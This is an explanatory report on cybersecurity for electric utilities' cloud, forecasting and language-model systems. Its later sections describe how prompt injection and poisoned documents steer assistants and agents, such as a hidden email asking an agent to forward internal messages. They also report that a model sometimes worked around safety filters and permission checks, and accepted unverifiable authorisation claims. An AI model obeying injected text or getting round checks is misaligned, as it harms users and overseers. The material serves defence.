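| 2. The pipeline asks the copy for recent readings | The copy's interface checks the pipeline's account | Utility, or the integrator that built the connection |
| 3. A gateway sends cleaned readings to cloud storage | The storage service checks the gateway's key and its permission to write | Cloud provider for the check, utility for the key and permissions |
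| 4. The endpoint reads the data and runs the model | The endpoint checks the pipeline's access token, a temporary digital pass | Cloud provider for the computers, utility or AI supplier for the model |
| 5. The pipeline puts the forecast in the intermediate zone | The pipeline checks the endpoint's certificate | Utility or integrator |
| 6. The control-room display fetches the forecast | The intermediate zone checks the display's account | Utility |

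An integrator is a company that connects products from different suppliers. These checks, like message authentication, can't show whether an attacker controls the computer or program at the other end.

The distributor also needs to check the forecast that comes back from the cloud. NCSC recommends comparing data at each network boundary with a definition of valid data and rejecting anything that doesn't match. For this feeder, a valid forecast might be 48 numbers between 0 and 12 megawatts with the right times attached. This check would block hidden code or a forecast of 500 megawatts, but not a false forecast within the range, such as 7.9 megawatts. Since the engineer only reads the forecast, the distributor could instead show it on an office-network screen in the control room, so that nothing from the cloud would have to enter the OT network.

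### Who is responsible for what

Cloud providers sell three main kinds of service. With infrastructure as a service, the utility rents computers and maintains the software on them. With platform as a service, the provider also maintains the operating system and the software that runs the model, while the utility supplies the model and data. With software as a service, the provider runs a finished application. The distributor's endpoint is a platform service. In all three, the utility still decides who gets an account, what data to send and how to use the answer.

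*Enhancing Cloud Cybersecurity* (Stewart, Morgan and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Idaho National Laboratory, describes a common misconception that moving to the cloud transfers all responsibility for security to the provider. This misconception can leave some security tasks undone. Suppose a thief uses the pipeline's token at 02:17. The cloud provider sees a valid token, and only the distributor knows that its pipeline sends requests on the hour. If the contract doesn't give the distributor access to the logs, probably nobody will notice a request outside that schedule.

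CISA advises utilities to specify in cloud contracts who handles data protection, access, incident response and audits. It also wants suppliers to warn customers when they discover that an AI product can give improper advice, and to let the operator switch AI features off.

### How attackers get in

Stolen passwords may be the simplest way in. In January 2026 a criminal offered 139 gigabytes of engineering data about Tampa Electric, Duke Energy Florida and American Electric Power for 6.5 bitcoin (just under $600,000), according to ITPro's *Hacker offering US engineering firm data online after alleged breach*. The seller claimed to have taken it from Pickett and Associates, which surveys and designs power lines. TechRadar's *Hackers claim breach of engineering firm* reported that the files included laser scans and maps of transmission corridors, and that Duke Energy was investigating.

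Agilicus' *Pwned Plans and Porous Perimeters*, a security vendor's blog post, cites the research company Hudson Rock's explanation that the thief reportedly used passwords collected by malware to enter cloud file-sharing systems without multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity. If so, the thief didn't need to enter any utility's network. Staff can provide a second proof, but a program can't approve a prompt on a phone, so the distributor can instead have its pipeline log in with tokens that expire after an hour and work only from the distributor's own network.

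An endpoint open to the whole internet lets anyone try to break in. pv magazine's *AI-enabled hacks expose remote shutdown risk in microinverters* (2026) describes a flaw in microinverters from the Chinese manufacturer APsystems, which convert the output of solar panels for household use. The article reports that the security company Jakkaru found about 100,000 vulnerable devices accessible online. The NCSC advises utilities to scan their public addresses regularly for equipment they didn't mean to expose. The distributor can also put its endpoint on a private connection.

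Some accounts have more permissions than they need. In 2025 the security company Forescout found 46 flaws in solar equipment and services from Sungrow, Growatt and SMA. An attacker could exploit the one SMA flaw through a demo account, according to TechRadar's *Solar grids could be hijacked and even potentially disabled*. Demo accounts are for looking around, so they should have almost no permissions. The distributor's pipeline needs to send readings and request forecasts, but it does not need to replace the model or create accounts.

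The software that loads models and answers requests can also have flaws. In August 2025, researchers at Wiz described a chain of vulnerabilities in NVIDIA's widely used Triton Inference Server that could have let an attacker without an account take over the server, steal its models and alter their answers. NVIDIA released a fix. The provider of a platform service has to install such fixes, but a utility that runs its own server has to install them itself.

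A cloud service shared by many customers has to keep their data separate. CISA's 2025 advisory *Growatt Cloud Applications* lists a type of flaw in which the service relies on an identifier that the user can change. A bank website with this type of flaw could show a customer the balance of any account whose number they typed in. A utility can ask an AI supplier to demonstrate, with two test accounts, that neither account gives access to the other's readings or forecasts.

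Suppliers also connect to equipment remotely, sometimes by routes the owner doesn't know about. Just Security describes reports of undocumented cellular radios in solar equipment that could bypass firewalls and allow unauthorised access. Such radios may have an innocent purpose, but the owner's firewall cannot filter traffic sent through them. SEIA (2026), the US solar industry's trade association, points out that remote access helps suppliers monitor equipment and install security fixes, and argues that good controls limit the risk. NCSC recommends one shared route for all suppliers through a gateway in the intermediate zone. The gateway relays and records each session, and the utility opens the connection only when a supplier needs it.

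### What someone can learn by querying a model

An attacker can learn about a model from its answers without breaking into anything. A simple linear forecaster has the form

forecast = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

where the x values are inputs such as temperature and recent load. It has n + 1 unknown constants, so n + 1 well-chosen queries give enough equations to calculate them all. If temperature is the only input, and the model returns 6.0 megawatts at 20 degrees and 8.0 at 30 degrees, then b is 0.2 and a is 2.0. Tramèr and colleagues used this approach in 2016 to copy models hosted by commercial services, including Amazon's. In 2024 Carlini and colleagues recovered one layer of two older OpenAI language models for less than $20 in queries.

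The distributor's neural network has ten million weights, so an attacker would more likely collect many questions and answers and train a new model to reproduce the answers. The new model would be less accurate than a stolen file but useful for the same purposes.

Queries can also reveal facts about the training data, because a model often fits records it has trained on better than new ones. In 2017 Shokri and colleagues used this difference to tell whether a record had been in a model's training data. On shopping data, they were right 94% of the time for a model built with Google's service and 74% for one built with Amazon's, compared with 50% for guessing. An attacker would learn little by confirming that the distributor trained its model on last summer's feeder loads, but the risk is greater for a model trained on individual households' meter readings or confidential fault reports.

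Rate limits slow both kinds of attack. Suppose a thief needs 50,000 examples to build a useful imitation of the model. The distributor's pipeline sends 24 requests a day, and the endpoint allows 30 to leave room for retries, so a thief with the pipeline's token could add six a day unnoticed. Each request returns forecasts for about 100 feeders. If the thief varies the inputs for each feeder separately, six requests provide 600 examples and the theft takes 83 days. Limiting the endpoint to 2,500 feeder forecasts a day, just above the 2,400 the distributor needs, would lengthen this to 500 days.

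CISA recommends logging access to AI endpoints and tracking how much data leaves through each device and account. Attempts to copy a forecasting model by querying it can produce odd patterns, such as January temperatures of 40 degrees or long series of requests that differ in one input. An attacker who sends only realistic weather is harder to notice, but learns less about how the model behaves in extremes. Rounding forecasts to the nearest 0.1 megawatts makes exact copying harder and hardly affects the engineer using them. A public chatbot needs much looser limits on requests than a forecasting model, since thousands of customers may use it on the day of a storm.

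### Platforms that manage thousands of devices

Makers of solar inverters, home batteries and meters often connect them to a cloud platform. Stewart, Morgan and Stolworthy (2024), in *Use Case-Informed Framework for Utility Cloud Migration*, note that a supplier's portal may be the only place to see certain data, and that cutting the connection may void a warranty. Stewart and Briones (2024), in *Cloud-Enabling the Electric Grid with Consequence-driven Approaches*, describe a utility with fewer than 50,000 customers and no operational technology (OT) of its own that uses a cloud service to manage customers' equipment. They ask whether the utility has acquired "shadow OT", since the service can affect the grid but the utility's staff might not treat it as a control system.

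The APsystems flaw was in the connection between the company's inverters and its cloud. Attackers could have used it to install altered firmware (the software built into a device), according to heise online's *APsystems*. Jakkaru warned that someone could have shut down tens of thousands of inverters at once. APsystems fixed the flaw after Jakkaru reported it.

The EZ1-M inverter delivers at most about 800 watts, so 100,000 of them produce 80 megawatts in full sun. The continental European grid keeps enough reserve to cover the sudden loss of 3,000 megawatts. This flaw alone could therefore hardly have caused a widespread blackout, even if the attacker had reached many of the roughly 600,000 APsystems installations. But Forescout's *SUN:DOWN* (2025) examined a much larger group of devices, and Forescout puts the combined output of residential solar systems at dozens of gigawatts. To cause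 a widespread blackout, an attacker would need to control several large platforms, or one that many manufacturers share.

Bitdefender's *60 Hurts per Second* describes how its researchers gained access to systems managing enough solar power, by their estimate, to run the United States. One of the companies involved, Solarman, licenses parts of its platform to other manufacturers, according to a copy of the analysis in Digital Forensics Magazine. A buyer who chooses two brands to spread risk may therefore still depend on a single cloud service.

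A much smaller shutdown could cause trouble on one feeder. Suppose 600 homes on the distributor's feeder have solar systems, each producing 5 kilowatts. Together they supply 3 megawatts of the feeder's 11.4-megawatt load, so the substation meter shows only 8.4. If an attacker shuts the systems down, the meter reading jumps to 11.4 megawatts. The forecasting model wouldn't have predicted this, because it was trained on data from days when the panels worked. Many smart meters contain a switch that can disconnect a home, so their platforms carry a similar risk.

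Manufacturers can reduce the damage by having devices accept only signed firmware and sending each update to a small group of devices first. They can also limit how many devices one account may switch off in an hour. The distributor can ask for these limits but usually can't check that they are in place.

The same dependence arises when utilities share a model supplier. Reese and colleagues consider it impractical for any single organisation to vet all the outside models and data it uses. If a forecasting company misses a backdoor, every utility that buys its forecasts may have the same weakness.

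### When a service stops

The distributor's forecast needs a weather feed, cloud storage and the endpoint. Suppose each is available 99.9% of the time and they fail independently. All three are then available

0.999 × 0.999 × 0.999 = 99.7% of the time.

The remaining 0.3% is about 26 hours of downtime a year, compared with just under 9 for a single service. A second endpoint can reduce this. If two endpoints each work 99.9% of the time and fail independently, both will be down at the same time for only about 32 seconds a year. But failures often have a common cause, such as a shared network or software update, so this figure is far too low.

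In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world, and staff at affected organisations had to restart them and delete files by hand. Microsoft's Azure cloud had a separate outage the day before, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The July 19th Global IT Outages* (2024). Stolworthy, Morgan and Stewart (2024), in *Lessons Learned for Responsible Use of Cloud in the Cirrus Project*, report that the CrowdStrike outage had no physical effect on electric utilities and disrupted the office systems of only a few. The loss of cloud services and trouble in related industries did cause some problems.

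Stolworthy and colleagues see three weaknesses to examine: dependence on one supplier, the way networks connect, and updates sent to many organisations at once. The outage provided fairly reassuring evidence about electricity supply in 2024, but weaker evidence about utilities that have since moved more of their operations into the cloud.

A failure at Amazon Web Services on 20 October 2025 lasted about 15 hours. Two parts of an automated address system interfered with each other and left the address entry for a database in one US region blank. Other Amazon services relied on that database, so the failure also affected companies that didn't use it directly. The outage lasted longer than the total downtime that 99.9% availability allows in a year and a half.

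The distributor could cope with 15 hours without its endpoint. Each forecast covers 48 hours, so at the end of the outage the last one would still cover the next 33, although it would rely on older weather data. To use it, the distributor must keep a copy in the intermediate zone. A platform that sends charging instructions to batteries every few minutes has no such margin, so its devices need safe settings to fall back on when they lose contact.

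### The Cirrus method

Idaho National Laboratory developed Cirrus, a web tool that helps electric utilities decide which applications belong in the cloud. It first asks about the utility's size, staff, security and existing cloud services. The utility then considers what each application must do and what would happen if it failed or worked incorrectly.

Stewart and Briones rate the consequences as low (1 point), medium (3) or high (5) in four categories. Safety has a weight of 4, the area or load affected and the duration each have 3, and cost has 1. A low duration score means all service returns within a day, and a high safety score means people could die. The utility chooses how many megawatts count as a low, medium or high loss.

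The table applies these weights to the distributor, using illustrative ratings. The total score is the sum of each rating multiplied by its weight, with a maximum of 55.

| Failure | Area | Duration | Safety | Cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A false forecast leads to an overload on one feeder | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| A platform disconnects customers' solar systems and batteries | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 25 |
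| An attacker controls breakers through a cloud SCADA system | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 47 |

In the migration framework, Stewart and colleagues suggest using the cloud for applications with low consequences. Applications with moderate consequences might combine cloud and local systems, and those with very serious consequences might stay out of the cloud. The distributor's forecaster could therefore remain where it is, while breaker control should stay on site. The total does not include the likelihood of each failure, and it depends heavily on who assigns the ratings. For example, an IT manager who thinks only of a missing forecast might give the forecaster a zero.

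The next step in Cirrus is to find ways to reduce the worst consequences. In *Responsible Use of Cloud Solutions*, Morgan, Stewart and Neumann (2025) advise utilities to remove features they don't need, introduce the rest gradually and work out the minimum data required to keep operating during an interruption. For the distributor, that minimum could be the last forecast, recent feeder loads and a public weather report. The method also covers tender documents, job advertisements and photographs that utilities publish without much thought, because these can reveal which systems they use. According to *Consequence Based Framework for Deployment of Cloud Solutions* (Stewart, Stolworthy and colleagues, 2025), the final report includes a checklist for buying cloud services and recommendations on training and staffing.

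For day-to-day operation, the laboratory's paper on cloud controls also recommends encryption, limited permissions, individual accounts and collecting logs in one place, where software can flag unusual changes. Staff also have to check default settings, because some cloud services give wide access at first, sometimes even to outsiders. The paper accepts text-message codes as a second proof of identity, but for external connections NCSC asks for methods that resist phishing. NCSC's advice is safer, since a fake login page can trick someone into typing in a code.

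Stewart and colleagues also recommend that utilities use private rather than shared clouds for energy operations. This would reduce the risk of weak separation between customers, but a private cloud can be too expensive for a small utility.

### When the cloud is safer than a local server

A rural utility might have two IT employees and one server. If a failed part takes 72 hours to replace, the server is down almost three times as long as the chain of cloud services is down in a typical year. The two employees also have to install security fixes, watch the logs and answer the phone. Stewart, Morgan and Stolworthy argue that smaller utilities can gain a lot from a major provider's security staff, monitoring and backups.

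Providers can also fix a flaw for all customers at once. DIVD's *Various vulnerabilities found in SolaX Cloud platform for solarpanel inverters* (2025), from a Dutch group that reports security flaws, describes several weaknesses in an inverter platform, at least one of them critical. SolaX fixed them in its own cloud, so customers had nothing to install. If each customer had run a separate copy, some would probably still be using the old version years later.

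Ukraine's national power company, Ukrenergo, has relied on Microsoft's cloud services to keep operating during missile strikes and cyberattacks. Distant data centres have an obvious advantage in a war. Stewart, Morgan and Stolworthy treat Ukrenergo's reliance on the cloud as a success, but their account draws on Microsoft's publicity, and nobody knows how Ukrenergo would have managed with its own servers.

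For a single understaffed utility, a good cloud provider is probably the safer choice for forecasting, maintenance records and backups. The comparison is less clear across a whole region, because a hundred badly maintained servers are likely to fail on different days, and neighbouring utilities can help one another. If all hundred utilities use the same platform, one stolen administrator account or faulty update could affect them all at once. Keeping critical SCADA controls on site and moving less important data and processing to the cloud, as the laboratory's controls paper suggests, would limit what they could lose at the same time.

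## Language-model assistants and agents in utility work

A distributor can check a load forecast by rejecting any number outside a set range, but no simple check can tell whether a language model's written recommendation is safe. An attacker can also influence the recommendation by changing a document the model reads, without access to the model or any sensor.

### How assistants and agents work

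The distributor's engineers use an assistant to answer questions about equipment. Its library holds 50,000 passages from manuals, fault tickets, network notes and supplier notices. Software converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When an engineer asks about a relay alarm, the software converts the question too and picks the five passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's. It combines these passages with the developer's standing instructions and the engineer's question, and the model writes an answer from the combined text.

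New documents can therefore improve the answers without retraining. But a single false passage can change an answer if it is among the five retrieved, and an attacker can write one to match a likely question. In 2024, Zou and colleagues added five false passages per question to collections of millions of passages, and the models gave the attackers' chosen answer about 90% of the time.

An agent is a language model that can also call tools, which are programs that act outside the model. The model writes a request in a fixed format, and the surrounding software carries it out and adds the result to the text the model continues from. The distributor's agent might look up readings in the historian copy, search old tickets, open a new one and email a repair crew.

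### How text becomes an instruction

The model receives all this material as one sequence of text. Markers separate the engineer's question from the retrieved passages, and developers train models to treat the two differently, but neither guarantees that they will. Prompt injection is text placed in a language model's input that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its user.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an email with a hidden request to forward a month of internal messages to an outside address. An agent asked to summarise the inbox may also forward the messages. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand people without knowing which of them use an agent.

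Any of the distributor's sources could contain such text. A customer could type it into an outage report that becomes a ticket, or a contractor could add it to a network note. Someone who broke into a supplier's website could put it in a manual. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) adds images, audio, messages from other agents and descriptions of outside tools to the possible sources.

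A document can also mislead the assistant without containing any instruction. If a supplier's notice gives a false safety limit, the assistant may repeat it even when defences against prompt injection block every hidden command.

### A poisoned notice in the control room

*SoK*, a review from the Australian research agency CSIRO (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), describes a transmission operator that uses a supplier's assistant to investigate incidents and plan maintenance. An attacker compromises one of the assistant's document sources, and the assistant recommends an unsafe but plausible switching action. A human operator, short of time and tired of alarms, accepts the recommendation because it looks like normal procedure. Other tools then reuse the wrong information, which delays recovery.

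The table illustrates this outline with a hypothetical case. During a storm, a power line disconnects and its relay shows an alarm. The attacker has altered a supplier's notice so that it describes this alarm as a known software error.

| Step | In this case | Check that could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker changes a source | The altered notice tells staff that they can re-energise the line without inspecting it | The library accepts only signed notices, and an engineer reviews each one |
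| The assistant retrieves the notice | It is the closest match to the operator's question | For switching questions, the software searches only the utility's approved procedures |
| The assistant recommends an action | "Re-energise the line" | Software outside the model blocks switching advice that has no matching procedure |
| The operator accepts | Ten other faults are waiting | A second person checks the procedure and asks the crew whether the line is intact |
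| The operator sends the command | The line has fallen across a road | The control system refuses the command until a crew has recorded an inspection |
| Other tools reuse the error | A ticket now records the alarm as false, and the assistant finds that ticket next time | AI-written text stays out of the library until an engineer has checked it |

Checking a signature can't detect a notice that was false when signed, so the distributor needs several of these checks. Protection equipment that works independently of the assistant might disconnect the line again, but a broken line on dry ground may draw too little current to trigger it.

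Thapa and colleagues offer the scenario as an illustration and did not test it. Only 23 of the 226 sources they reviewed dealt with how AI failures spread between systems, and they call this evidence sparse. The operator's mistake is therefore more plausible than a wider chain of failures.

### Measured success rates

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan. The 464 participants made 272,000 attempts at indirect prompt injection against 13 leading models that called tools, wrote code or operated a computer. At least some attempts succeeded against every model.

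In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on long tasks in which the agent could run any command on an isolated computer. They hid attacks in places such as file names, configuration files and program output, and counted an attack as successful only if it influenced what the agent did or decided. Models explicitly refused in at most 1% of runs.

Anthropic tests its Claude models in several settings. VentureBeat reported the coding results for Opus 4.8, and The Decoder covered its successor in *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

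| Models | Test conditions | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 13 models (Dziemian and colleagues) | Public competition, 41 scenarios | From 0.5% of attempts (Claude Opus 4.5) to 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| 19 models (Nguyen and colleagues) | 40 long tasks, 56 kinds of attack | 3.2% to 41.9%, with an average of 19.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (VentureBeat) | Coding, one attempt by an automated attacker | 7.03%, or 2.09% with extra safeguards |
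| Claude Opus 4.8 (The Decoder) | Gray Swan's general test, up to 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (The Decoder) | Gray Swan's general test, up to 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (The Decoder) | 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's own software | 0% |

Newer models have continued to improve. Fable 5.1, released on 1 September 2026, was Anthropic's most resistant model to that date on an outside test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, released three weeks later, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test. Progress on related weaknesses has been less even. For example, Anthropic found that Fable 5.1's underlying model accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5. An attacker could exploit this by posing as the shift manager in a ticket.

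Zero successes in 129 scenarios is a very good result, but it doesn't prove that the true rate is zero. If the scenarios were a random sample, the true rate could still be as high as about 2.3% at the 95% confidence level. In December 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

Low success rates also add up when an attacker can keep trying. At 0.5% per attempt, a hundred independent attempts would have about a 39% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, because if one message fails against a model, similar ones probably will too, but an attacker can send a hundred outage reports with almost no effort.

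### What the rates mean for a utility

None of these tests used a utility's assistant. They mostly measured harmful actions by agents, such as leaking a password or changing a file, so they can't show how often a false notice would lead to dangerous advice.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test with Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, on 85 recorded tasks. Every place where Shade could hide an attack had to be open to outsiders and accept text of any length. The distributor can make its system harder to attack than the test systems by limiting outage reports to 200 characters and keeping them out of the library that its engineers search.

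A utility may be more exposed in other ways. A small utility that wants to keep its data on site might choose a model that fits on one server, and Nguyen and colleagues tested several models of that size. The newest models they tested were older than the current leaders, so the 19.6% average is a poor guide to the strongest models. A utility that connects a leading model to its own software may not get the safeguards in the developer's products. Those safeguards reduced the coding rate for Opus 4.8 by more than two-thirds.

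The distributor also can't judge how well an assistant resists attack from its model's reputation alone. Nguyen and colleagues found that attacks tended to succeed less often on models that scored higher on a demanding knowledge test, but the correlation was weak (−0.28). In *LivePI* (2026), attacks through a group chat worked on every model, at least partly because of how the agent software handled chat messages. The Beam report also warns against close comparisons between models, since Gray Swan trained Shade against Claude. The distributor would learn more by testing its complete assistant with its own documents and tools.

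### Unapproved tools and leaked documents

An engineer who pastes a fault log into a public chatbot during an outage may get useful help within seconds, but the log may also contain relay settings, a substation's name and a password left in a comment. Thapa and colleagues call this shadow AI, meaning the use of AI tools without approval, security review or records. If the chatbot company later suffers a breach, the distributor won't know which of its data was exposed because it has no record of what was shared.

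Thapa and colleagues warn that network descriptions, procedures and credentials in prompts can leak in several ways. The model supplier may store the prompts in logs that its staff or an intruder could read. It may also train a later model on them, and language models can sometimes reproduce text from their training data. Logs are probably the greater danger, because an intruder can read them directly. The review does not describe a confirmed leak from a utility, but the breach at Fireworks AI showed that unauthorised people can obtain data held by a model supplier.

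An approved assistant can leak documents too. If its library includes every network diagram, a contractor could get answers from diagrams they have no permission to open. The search software should apply each user's permissions before it selects passages.

Network diagrams stay useful to attackers for years, so they need stricter limits than most documents. CISA recommends screening prompts and answers with data loss prevention software, which looks for sensitive material and blocks it. This software can recognise a password or a confidentiality label, but may miss a description of a network in an engineer's own words.

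Banning AI is unlikely to be enough. Bochman's *AI Guardrails #1* and later papers in the same series for the engineering firm West Yost note that some water utilities have tried bans, but suppliers are adding AI to the SCADA and maintenance software that utilities already use. Under a ban, engineers also still have the same problems to solve during an outage. Staff have less reason to use a public assistant if the utility provides an approved one, with a contract that forbids training on prompts and limits how long the supplier keeps them.

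### Limiting what an assistant can read and do

The distributor should start with a library of approved sources. Each document needs an owner, a version number and a review date, and the assistant should show the passages each answer is based on. Tickets and emails are useful but come from many people, so the software can keep them in a separate collection and label them unverified.

Nguyen and colleagues tested standing instructions that tell a model to distrust commands in outside text. On a set of especially successful attacks, the instructions cut the success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%, although some models became worse at their normal tasks. Separate filter models designed for chatbots still let about 44% of attacks succeed.

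Since some attacks will get through, the distributor also has to limit what they can achieve. An agent that can both read private data and act for the user is exposed to prompt injection, according to Anthropic, so removing either ability reduces the danger. CISA's example of a maintenance system has read-only access to OT data. The distributor could set these limits:

| Tool | What the agent may do | What a person must do |
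|---|---|---|
| Historian copy | Read the last 30 days for one feeder | Approve larger exports |
| Tickets | Write a draft | Check and submit it |
| Email | Write a draft | Choose the recipient and send it |
| Switching | Find the approved procedure | Plan, check and send every command |

The historian, ticket and email systems have to enforce these limits, because telling the model to follow them is not enough. In fewer than 0.01% of the responses Anthropic monitored during internal use, the model behind Fable 5.1 worked around safety filters or broken permission checks to finish a user's task. Enforcing the limits in these systems also helps if someone steals an engineer's password and gives the agent harmful orders directly. In Anthropic's agent tests without production safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model tested.

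Developers can also make an agent choose its tool calls before it reads any outside text. If an engineer asks for a summary of today's tickets, the plan contains one search and one summary, so an instruction hidden in a ticket can't make the agent send an email. The instruction can still distort the summary, and an agent with a fixed plan can't follow up on anything unexpected.

Human approval works only if people have the time and information to disagree. The approval screen should show the exact action and a live reading from the equipment, because an attacker may have influenced the model's explanation. An operator asked to approve 60 minor requests a shift will probably stop reading them, so the distributor should require approval only for important actions. CISA suggests sending AI recommendations through the utility's existing process for approving changes. It also advises training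 staff to check those recommendations by other means, such as a separate sensor or direct observation.

After an incident, investigators need to know what information the model received. The distributor should record each question, the retrieved passages and their versions, every tool call, the answer and the name of anyone who approved an action. If the distributor later discovers a false notice, it can then find every answer that relied on it. CISA wants the AI system to have its own identity in the logs, so that investigators don't mistake its actions for a person's. These records contain the same sensitive material as the prompts, so they need equally strict access limits.

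### Safety decisions and the case for assistants

According to CISA, language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in OT. Even without an attacker, they can produce false answers that look plausible, and the agency considers them too unreliable for such decisions. Bochman quotes a similar position from the International Society of Automation, which rules out generative AI for autonomous control where failure would have serious consequences but accepts its use if a human makes the final decision.

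Many utilities have good reasons to want an assistant. Bochman writes that 30% to 40% of the workforce at many water organisations will retire within a few years, often taking undocumented knowledge with them. A new operator may not know why a pump station behaves oddly or which repairs have failed. In a hypothetical example from Bochman, an assistant matches a drop in pressure to 23 earlier incidents, of which 18 were frozen service pipes and three were broken mains. That would help a junior employee on a night shift decide where to send a crew.

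The evidence for these benefits comes mainly from early trials and expectations. Bochman recommends that utilities first run such systems in an advisory role and try to make them fail. He is much more cautious about agents. After a security conference in April 2026, he concluded that only the best-resourced water utilities should consider experimenting with agents in or near their operations, and that the other 99% should wait.

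## Limiting the damage when one part is compromised

Defences against false readings, poisoned data, altered models and stolen accounts all sometimes fail. A utility therefore has to assume that an attacker will eventually control a sensor, dataset, model or cloud account, and design the rest of the system to keep the physical process safe.

Suppose the example distributor also uses its forecast to run a battery on the feeder. The battery stores 8 megawatt-hours (MWh) and can deliver 2 megawatts. A program schedules it to cover any forecast load above 10 megawatts, and the distributor buys the rest of the power a day ahead. An attacker with a stolen cloud account raises the recent load readings, so the model predicts 11.5 megawatts from 14:00 to 18:00 the next day, although the real load will stay near 8.4 megawatts.

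Without safeguards, the battery delivers 1.5 MW for four hours and has only 2 MWh left at 18:00, when a line fault might require all 8 MWh. The distributor also buys 12.4 MWh more than it needs. If it pays $150 per MWh and resells the surplus at $60, it loses about $1,100. A similar error on all 100 feeders would cost about $110,000 a day.

### Network zones and one-way links

A network zone is a group of devices behind a firewall or similar barrier that controls traffic in and out. If someone takes over the computer that receives the forecast, zones let them reach only the few devices that computer needs for its job, whereas on a network without zones they could try to connect to every relay and PLC.

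CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (29 April 2026), published with the FBI and the US Departments of War, Energy and State, treats zones as one of the most effective protections in OT. It recommends that each zone be able to keep working if its outside links fail. The battery's zone would therefore need its own meter, clock and default schedule. Zones can fail because staff carry USB drives between isolated networks and write firewall rules that allow too much.

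Zones would stop the attacker from using the cloud account to open a breaker, but they would not block the false forecast, because it travels along a permitted route.

If the OT network pushes its data out to a staging area, as CISA recommends, an attacker who takes over the AI system has no standing connection into that network. A firewall can enforce this one-way flow, but a software flaw or a wrong rule can let traffic back in. A data diode enforces it in hardware. Typically, a light source on the OT side feeds an optical fibre with only a receiver at the other end, so no change of settings can send data back.

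The receiver therefore can't request lost data again. If 100 feeders each report every four seconds, they send 2.16 million readings a day, and a loss rate of 0.1% would leave about 2,160 gaps. Sending every reading twice would reduce this to about two if the losses were independent. Losses often come in bursts, so the sender should wait a few seconds before repeating a reading.

The diode also blocks the forecast from coming back. Engineers can read it on an office-network screen in the control room, and one of them could type four hourly values into the battery's schedule, but nobody could type 48 values for each of 100 feeders every hour.

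A second diode could carry forecasts inward, but two diodes in opposite directions form a two-way path. An attacker who controlled the computers at both ends could send commands through one and receive results through the other. The distributor should use separate computers for each direction and check the format of all incoming data.

Alternatively, the distributor could run the model inside the OT network and bring in a signed new version every few months. An attacker could then no longer use the stolen cloud account to change live forecasts. However, the model would still need weather data from outside the network, and the distributor would have to maintain the server. This is probably worth the trouble for a model that controls equipment, while a separate screen is cheaper for one that only advises people.

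### Limits, protective equipment and approval

A hard limit is a rule in the equipment that receives the AI system's output, stored where the AI system cannot change it. For example, the battery's PLC could block discharge below half charge. CISA suggests setting read and write permissions for individual values in a PLC, so the scheduling program could change the discharge rate but not the minimum charge.

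The distributor could also reject any forecast more than 25% above the load that SCADA measured at the same hour the day before. The limit would be 10.5 megawatts, so the distributor would reject the forecast of 11.5, but an attacker who knew the rule would send 10.5 instead.

| Safeguards in place | Charge left at 18:00 | Excess power bought |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 MWh | 12.4 MWh |
| Minimum charge | 4 MWh | 12.4 MWh |
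| Minimum charge and 25% rule, with the attacker sending 10.5 megawatts | 6 MWh | 8.4 MWh |
| An engineer rejects the forecast and a sound fallback replaces it | 8 MWh | Only the fallback's own error |

Tighter limits leave less room for an attacker but reject more genuine forecasts. In a sudden heat wave, load might rise by more than 25% in a day, just when the network needs the battery. An engineer should therefore decide whether to use each rejected forecast. If the rule wrongly rejected 1% of the distributor's 2,400 feeder forecasts a day, engineers would have 24 to review. Checking only one day-ahead forecast per feeder would reduce this to about one.

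Independent protective equipment measures physical conditions directly and acts without relying on the AI system or the network. An overcurrent relay disconnects an overloaded line, and the battery's own protection shuts it down if the cells overheat. Neither would act in this example, because a half-empty battery is physically normal. Protective equipment prevents fires and injuries, but it doesn't prevent needless spending or low reserves.

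Safety systems also have to be independent of the control systems. Modern protective relays are small computers whose settings engineers can change over a network. In 2017, attackers used malware called Trisis against the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. CISA recommends keeping safety systems separate from control systems, so that someone who takes over one cannot reach the other.

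An engineer who approves the battery schedule might notice that 11.5 megawatts is far above the current load on a mild day. This check works only if the comparison data arrive by another route. If the attacker had also raised the temperature forecast, a high load would look reasonable. Human approval is practical for a day-ahead schedule, but a controller that must respond within a second has to rely on limits and protective equipment.

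In its AI guidance, CISA advises utilities to decide in advance when to return to conventional automation or manual operation. The distributor might switch when the forecast has been wrong by more than 15% for three hours, and require an engineer's approval to switch back. The fallback needs its own source of data, because a spreadsheet that reads the same altered load records would produce the same error.

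### Cyber-informed engineering

Engineers can sometimes design a system so that no digital attack can cause a particular dangerous outcome. This is the aim of cyber-informed engineering, which *Cyber-Informed Engineering (CIE) Guide for States* (Culler, Lampe et al., 2025) explains for US state energy offices and utility regulators. The method starts with the worst consequences and works back to the digital functions that could cause them. Its 12 principles include removing unneeded features, adding physical or manual controls, and planning for the loss of automation.

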